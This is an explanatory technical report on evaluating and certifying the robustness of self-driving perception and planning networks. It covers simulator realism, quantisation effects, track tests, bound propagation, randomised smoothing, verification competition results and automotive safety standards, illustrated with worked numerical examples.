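Rare-event sampling reduces the number of simulated drives needed when most crashes come from unusual situations. If a pedestrian steps out suddenly on 1% of drives, and the car crashes on 20% of those and 0.01% of the others, its overall crash rate is about 0.21%. A test of 1,000 random drives would produce only about two crashes on average, too few to measure the rate well. Testers can instead simulate 500 drives with the pedestrian and 500 without, and weight the two crash rates by 0.01 and 0.99. This estimate is about as precise as one from 9,200 random drives. However, the weights have to come from real traffic. If pedestrians actually step out on 3% of drives, the estimate will be about a third of the true rate. The estimate also leaves out crashes in situations that nobody thought to simulate.

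### Simulators and their realism

Simulators differ in where their images come from, and this affects which driving models they can test fairly.

| Platform | Source of images | Main limitation for robustness tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Computer graphics | Models trained on real photographs see unfamiliar images |
| PreScan | Computer graphics | The realism gap differs between networks |
| VISTA | Recordings of real drives | Works only near the recorded path |
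| Wang and colleagues' method | None: detection rates from real films | Covers only the filmed objects, distances and light |
| Geng and colleagues' platform | A generative model | Generated images make detection much worse |
| Donkey Car | Real camera on a 1:16-scale car | Low speed and no traffic |

Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated road scenes from PreScan with real recordings that had similar steering angles. For two of their networks, the average steering errors on the real and simulated versions were within 2.5 degrees of each other in about 96% of cases. For the third, Chauffeur, the figure was 66%, and its error was larger on the simulated images whenever the two disagreed. Ul Haq and colleagues suspect that Chauffeur had learned to depend on the texture of real photographs. They conclude that simulated data can replace real data, because the average difference was small for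 all three networks. But a gap that affects two networks unequally is a serious problem when comparing them. Adversarial training changes how much a network depends on fine texture, so a simulator could make a network trained this way look better or worse than it would on a real road.

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator trained on nuScenes so that models such as UniAD and VAD can drive in scenes that look like their training data. A traffic simulator moves the vehicles, the generator draws what the car's cameras would see, and the car follows the driving model's plan. The platform can also make a nearby vehicle follow a path that is likely to cause a collision. Across 500 segments of real traffic, these paths cut the share that UniAD completed from 87% to 40%, and the share that VAD completed from 81% to 41%.

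The generated images look realistic, but UniAD performs worse on them than on real ones. Its detection score was 37.93 on the original nuScenes images and 18.46 on generated copies of the same scenes, although its map of the drivable area was only slightly worse (69.15 against 63.07). Geng and colleagues describe the gap as minimal on most measures, but losing half the detection score is as large an effect as some attacks have. A model hardened against pixel changes might do better on this platform only because it tolerates the generator's flaws. Anyone using such a platform should therefore first compare the standard and hardened models on real and generated images of the same scenes. The crash rates under hostile traffic also need weighting before they can be applied to ordinary roads, because the platform deliberately selects dangerous behaviour.

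*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) makes the most direct comparison between simulated and physical driving under perturbation. The researchers built a simulated copy of a small electric car and its 11-metre indoor track, then trained three steering networks for the simulator and three for the physical car. All six networks drove 50 clean laps without leaving the track. The researchers then ran 642 single laps with corrupted or attacked images.

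| Test | Result | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions, 285 laps each | Left the track for good | 53% | 67% |
| Lighting changes only, 45 laps each | Completed without error | 40% | 16% |
| Adversarial perturbation, 36 laps each | Left the track for good | 78% | 61% |

The simulator made ordinary corruptions look less harmful than they were on the physical track, and attacks look more harmful. Chauffeur completed all 12 laps under attack on the physical track but only four without error in the simulator. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural noise in real images disrupts the attack. If the same pattern holds for full-size cars, simulated tests will exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training and understate the effect of bad light. The evidence is limited to a car that drove at 5 kilometres per hour with no traffic. Fog, rain and snow were also exceptions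 to the pattern, as they did slightly more harm in the simulator than on the physical car.

Using two simulators partly protects against the faults of either. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) proposes combining the results of two simulators to predict failures in a third, more faithful one. If hardening helps in one simulator but not the other, a team should find out why before trusting either result.

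### The compiled and quantised model

The network that researchers test is usually not quite the program that runs in the car. Engineers compile it for the car's chip, which merges layers and changes the order of the arithmetic. They often also quantise it, which means storing weights and intermediate values with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. Quantisation replaces a value $z$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

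$$Q(z) = \Delta \cdot \operatorname{round}(z/\Delta)$$

For values between −6 and 6, 8 bits allow 256 levels about 0.047 apart, so each rounding error is at most about 0.024. Rounding can erase a tiny perturbation or push a value near a decision boundary onto the wrong side. Over many layers the errors may cancel out or add up, so engineers have to measure the effect on each model.

Quantisation also makes fragile models look robust. Suppose the chip rounds the toy pedestrian detector's score to the nearest 0.5. The original image scores 0.6, which rounds to 0.5. A very small change to any pixel leaves the rounded score at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction in which to change the image. But the perturbation computed on the unrounded detector still works, because it lowers the score to −0.28, which rounds to −0.5. This is gradient masking again, caused by the hardware format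 instead of a defence. Engineers can avoid it by ignoring the rounding when they compute the gradient but keeping it when they compute the score. They can also compute attacks on the full-precision model and run them on the quantised one, or use attacks that do not need gradients.

A sensible first test is to run several thousand recorded frames through both versions and compare the planned paths. If the paths differ noticeably, the earlier results may not apply to the car. The team should then repeat the adaptive attacks and a sample of the closed-loop drives, with the simulator feeding images to the car's own computer. The images should be resized and compressed as they are on the road, since these steps can weaken a perturbation or change the results on unperturbed images.

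This set-up also measures delay. Hardened networks often need to be larger, and if the model takes 50 milliseconds longer to respond, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another metre before reacting. If the computer cannot keep up and skips frames, the tracker receives fewer detections, and the car may cope less well with a short attack than it did in the simulator.

### Confirmation on a track

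A track test adds real light, real printed patches, and the delays and imperfections of real brakes and steering, but it allows few runs. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) notes that moving from simulation to closed tracks increases fidelity but adds complexity and reduces efficiency, and it recommends combining simulation, track and road tests. Thirty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%, so a track test cannot establish that a car is safe or detect a small difference between two models.

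Track tests can show whether the simulator's predictions were right. Before the first run, the team should write down what it expects in each scenario, such as the distance at which the car will detect a sign and begin to brake. With continuous measurements like these, the team can detect a discrepancy in far fewer runs than by counting crashes. The scenarios should include some in which the models did well in simulation, because missing a real failure is more dangerous than predicting a false one. Stocco and colleagues found that they could halve the number of physical tests by choosing simulated successes in which the network had been unusually uncertain. They measured uncertainty by leaving dropout switched on and comparing repeated predictions for the same image.

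The standard and hardened models should both drive on the track, with and without the physical patch, in alternating runs so that changing light does not favour either. If the car with the hardened model brakes later than predicted on clean runs, the team should correct the simulator and repeat the four comparisons before drawing any conclusion about safety.

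## What can be proved, and what evidence do safety standards ask for?

When an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, and a few thousand simulated drives can only show that the failure rate is below some limit. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within the budget, including those nobody has tried, changes the output beyond a stated limit. For networks with a Lipschitz constraint, the proof follows from the design. For ordinary networks, engineers can use bound propagation, which calculates how far the output can move, or randomised smoothing, which replaces a single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input.

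### Bound propagation

The simplest version carries an interval, the lowest and highest possible value, through every layer. Suppose a detector takes two pixels, $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 60$, and has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 140), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2$$

The score is 40 − 20 = 20, and a positive score means "pedestrian". With a budget of 8 per pixel, $x_1$ lies between 92 and 108 and $x_2$ between 52 and 68, so $h_1$ lies between 24 and 56 and $h_2$ between 4 and 36. From these intervals, the lowest possible score appears to be 24 − 36 = −12. Because this is negative, the intervals do not prove that the detector still reports the pedestrian.

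In fact the detector is safe at this budget. The figure of −12 combines the lowest $h_1$, which needs a dark first pixel, with the highest $h_2$, which needs a bright one, and the first pixel can't be both. Linear bounds avoid this by writing each neuron as a formula in the pixels. Both neurons stay above zero here, so the score is $(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 140) = 140 - 2x_2$, which is never below 4. The detector is safe for every budget below 10, but intervals can prove this only for budgets below 5. In deeper networks the gap usually widens with every layer.

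If a neuron can be either on or off within the budget, no single formula gives its output exactly, so the verifier encloses the output between two straight lines. When the resulting bound is too loose, branch and bound treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and bounds each one. Fifty such neurons could require $2^{50}$ cases. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) note in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that formally verifying deep networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. They consider complete verification of a system's operating conditions infeasible for images and video.

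Training can make a proof easier to find by minimising the loss at the computed bounds instead of on attacked images. This lowers accuracy, and it left the person-following robot's provably safe networks too inaccurate to drive acceptably.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size, because it needs only the network's outputs. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives this answer with probability at least $p$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

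$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this radius is the best possible without further knowledge of the network. A perturbation of length $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and in the worst case this lowers the probability of the winning answer from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. The answer keeps its majority until that value reaches one half, which happens when $r = R$.

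With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers a change of 2.7/255 in every value. On a colour camera image of 1600 by 900 pixels, the same radius covers a change of only $0.58/\sqrt{4{,}320{,}000}$ per value, or about 0.07/255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, which is also outside the radius. To guarantee 8/255 on the camera image with the same $p$, the noise would need a standard deviation 28 times the range from black to white.

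The program also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If all $n$ copies agree, $0.001^{1/n}$ is a lower bound on $p$, with a 0.1% risk of being wrong. A lower bound of 0.99 takes 688 copies if they all agree, and about 3,400 if 99.5% of them do.

A planner that decides ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per frame, or 0.15 milliseconds for each of the 688 copies. A small network that takes 5 milliseconds per image would need 3.4 seconds for all 688. The driving VLA Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on one data-centre GPU in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests, so certifying one frame would take 1.5 to 3 hours. Engineers could certify recorded frames in advance and use fewer votes on the road. But the proof applies to the voting system, so a car that runs the network once per frame doesn't have the guarantee.

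The risk of error also adds up across frames. At ten frames a second, a 0.1% risk per frame allows up to 36 false certificates an hour. Lowering the rate to one every 10,000 hours takes about 1,960 copies of each frame, all in agreement.

Noise with σ = 0.25 is heavy, at about 64 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, so networks usually need training on noisy images before smoothing works well. Alpamayo R1 tolerates noise of this strength fairly well on average, since even level 70 added only 0.3 metres to its planning error in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's study. However, smoothing also needs the outputs for the noisy copies to agree, and even at the weaker level 50 the plan moved by more than 5 metres, on the study's summed measure, in 61% of scenes.

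### Smoothing boxes, pixels and paths

Voting makes little sense for a steering angle or the edge of a box, because two noisy copies almost never give the same number. Median smoothing, introduced by Chiang and colleagues in 2020, instead returns the median output over the noisy copies. After any perturbation of length up to $R$, the new median lies between the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ quantiles of the outputs for noisy copies of the original image. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.58$, these are the 1st and 99th percentiles. If 98% of the noisy copies give a planned position between 20 centimetres left and 30 centimetres right of the lane centre, with 1% beyond each side, then apart from sampling error, no perturbation within the radius can move the median plan outside that range.

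Chiang and colleagues applied the method to object detection. Detectors return a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, so the method sorts the boxes and then takes the median of each coordinate. It needs no retraining and works with any detector, but it has the same small radius on large images.

In 2021, Fischer and colleagues extended smoothing by votes to segmentation and tested it on Cityscapes street scenes. Among a million pixels, some votes look decisive by chance, so their method corrects for the number of pixels and gives no label where the vote is too close. A missing label may be harmless on the far pavement but not on a distant cyclist. A later method, COMMIT, certifies detectors that combine a camera with lidar against small rotations and shifts of a vehicle in CARLA scenes. Such movements are closer to what happens on a road than independent changes to every pixel.

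### What verification tools have managed

Every year, researchers test their verification software on shared problems in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a region of possible inputs and a property the output should have. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, won in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results.

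| Task | Input values | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, everyday photographs | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
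| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters. Its 17 proofs do not show that it withstands changes of 8/255 across whole images, because the properties vary in how many pixels may change, from one chosen pixel to all of them.

The YOLO result is the most relevant to driving, but this detector has a much smaller backbone than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A 1600-by-900 camera image has over 500 times as many pixels. The property requires only that at least one box still finds the object, so a proof does not rule out false boxes elsewhere. The network was trained adversarially with an ℓ1 penalty, and it isn't clear how many properties the tools could have proved without that training.

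The traffic sign networks store their weights as plus or minus one to save computation. Researchers tested them by changing pixel values by 1 to 15, and α,β-CROWN found an altered image that caused an error in all but two cases. The Collins Aerospace benchmark has the inputs closest in size to a camera image, with over a quarter as many values, and the tools disproved all six of its properties.

The moving-camera benchmark covers changes in geometry, which a limit on pixel changes describes badly. But the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 20 metres per second travels 0.01 millimetres in half a microsecond, while its camera takes a new frame about every 50 milliseconds.

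*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger event, with 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The YOLO, traffic sign and transformer problems moved into the main track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per property for VGG16 and five minutes for YOLO. Engineers therefore still compute a proof for a single image offline rather than in a moving car.

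Verification software can also be wrong. One benchmark in 2025 contained only false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, yet one tool reported 12 of them as proved and another reported 18. On two CIFAR-100 networks, the tool NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 of them, so the two tools conflict on at least 19. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain both the conflict and why NNV reported more YOLO proofs than the winner (71 against 61).

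Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one type of hardware but failed on another because of rounding. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples in 2026, but acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how a computer runs the network. A proof for the full-precision model does not automatically hold for the quantised version in the car.

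### Proofs for a car that steers itself

A proof about single images does not show that a car stays in its lane. Closed-loop verification combines a bound on the network's output with equations for how the car moves. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second decides every tenth of a second, and is $y$ metres from the lane centre. Its network should choose a heading of $-0.1y$ radians relative to the lane, and a verifier has proved that the heading is never more than $e$ radians from this value. Since the car travels 2 metres per step, its next offset satisfies

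$$|y_{t+1}| \le 0.8\,|y_t| + 2e$$

With $e = 0.02$, a car that starts at most 0.2 metres off-centre is still at most 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2 metres off-centre one step later. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the car never leaves that strip. With $e = 0.1$, the calculation guarantees only that a car within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre, but a 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line when it is 0.85 metres off-centre. The proof therefore works only if $e$ is below 0.085 radians, or about 5 degrees, which gives robust training a concrete target that a score under PGD does not provide.

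Bounding $e$ for a camera is the difficult part, because the bound has to hold for every image the car could see from a given position. Researchers replace the camera with a generative network that generates the image from a few numbers. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins such a network to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network takes four inputs, which are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The task is to prove that the steering command stays within a fixed margin of a linear rule, much like the margin $e$ above. α,β-CROWN proved this in 59 of 60 cases and disproved it in the other.

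These proofs cover only views that the generator can produce, so they may not cover rain on the lens, a lorry that hides the lane markings or a printed patch. They also assume that the equations of motion are correct, and a car on ice doesn't follow the ones above.

The systems are much smaller when verifiers check safety or stability directly over a range of states. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a simulated quadrotor with a network of 275 parameters. It also settled all 12 problems in a set of safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, six of them by finding a counterexample. The 2026 competition added 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, but these do not involve a planner such as UniAD. No published closed-loop proof seems to cover a planner of that size.

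### What the standards ask for

The older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It fits neural networks poorly. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis that found about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog.

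ISO 21448 describes a hazard as the result of a chain of causes. Abrecht and colleagues apply this chain to neural networks, using a stop sign as an example. The network is brittle, a patch in the scene triggers the brittleness, the detector misses the sign, and the car may fail to stop. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and keep checking this once the cars are on the road.

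Robustness evidence starts with the conditions the car will meet. Priyadershi and Frtunikj chose noise, fog and poor light for their tests partly because they consider robustness to operating conditions mandatory under ISO 21448 and gradient attacks mostly academic. Deliberate attacks on vehicles mainly come under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. However, Abrecht and colleagues treat an adversarial patch as a triggering condition, so a team may have to consider it in both the safety and cybersecurity analyses.

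ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Engineers following it derive requirements for an AI component from the safety needs of the whole vehicle, show that the data and trained model meet them, and assemble the results into a safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and must review after three years.

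The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to state a robustness property over a region of inputs and check it with formal methods such as bound propagation. ISO has been drafting a third part on statistical methods. The series helps a team describe a test or proof precisely, but it does not specify how large a perturbation the test or proof should cover for a car.

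The United Nations adopted rules for fully driverless systems in two documents on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the second also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own. The second document's main requirements, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), are a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after the cars go on sale, and validation in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

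Both documents rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has to choose robustness tests that fit its own system and defend the choice, rather than simply reach a required score under AutoAttack. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The document for countries that require prior approval takes effect about six months after formal notification, so it cannot apply before the end of 2026.

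### A training method in a safety argument

Suppose a team worries that stickers on stop signs will make its car drive through junctions, so it gives the detector adversarial training with printed patches. A safety argument that cites only this training as evidence that the car is safe would be weak. Abrecht and colleagues name adversarial training and sensor fusion as possible mitigations, but they point out that engineers have to evaluate a mitigation on a concrete system and usually cannot carry it over to another use without adapting it.

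In a sound argument, the training is a measure taken to meet a requirement, such as "the car runs fewer than 25 stop signs per million, with or without stickers". The evidence is the measured behaviour of the car with each detector. In this invented example, 10 signs in every million carry a sticker:

| Signs run per million stops | Standard detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| With a sticker | 3 | 0.1 |
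| Without a sticker | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 23 | 30.1 |

The training prevents 97% of the failures caused by stickers, but it raises failures on ordinary signs from 20 to 30 per million stops. As a result, only the car with the standard detector meets the target. A report that covered only signs with stickers would have supported the wrong decision. Detecting the increase on ordinary signs would take about 3.9 million simulated stops per detector.

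The evidence would be just as strong if the team had achieved the same failure rates by another method, such as collecting more photographs of damaged signs. But the argument depends on the assumption that 10 signs in a million carry a sticker, which is one reason ISO 21448 and the UN rules require monitoring on the road. If monitoring showed that the true number was 100, the car with the standard detector would run 50 signs per million and the car with the hardened detector would run 31. The hardened detector would then be the safer choice, although neither car would meet the requirement.
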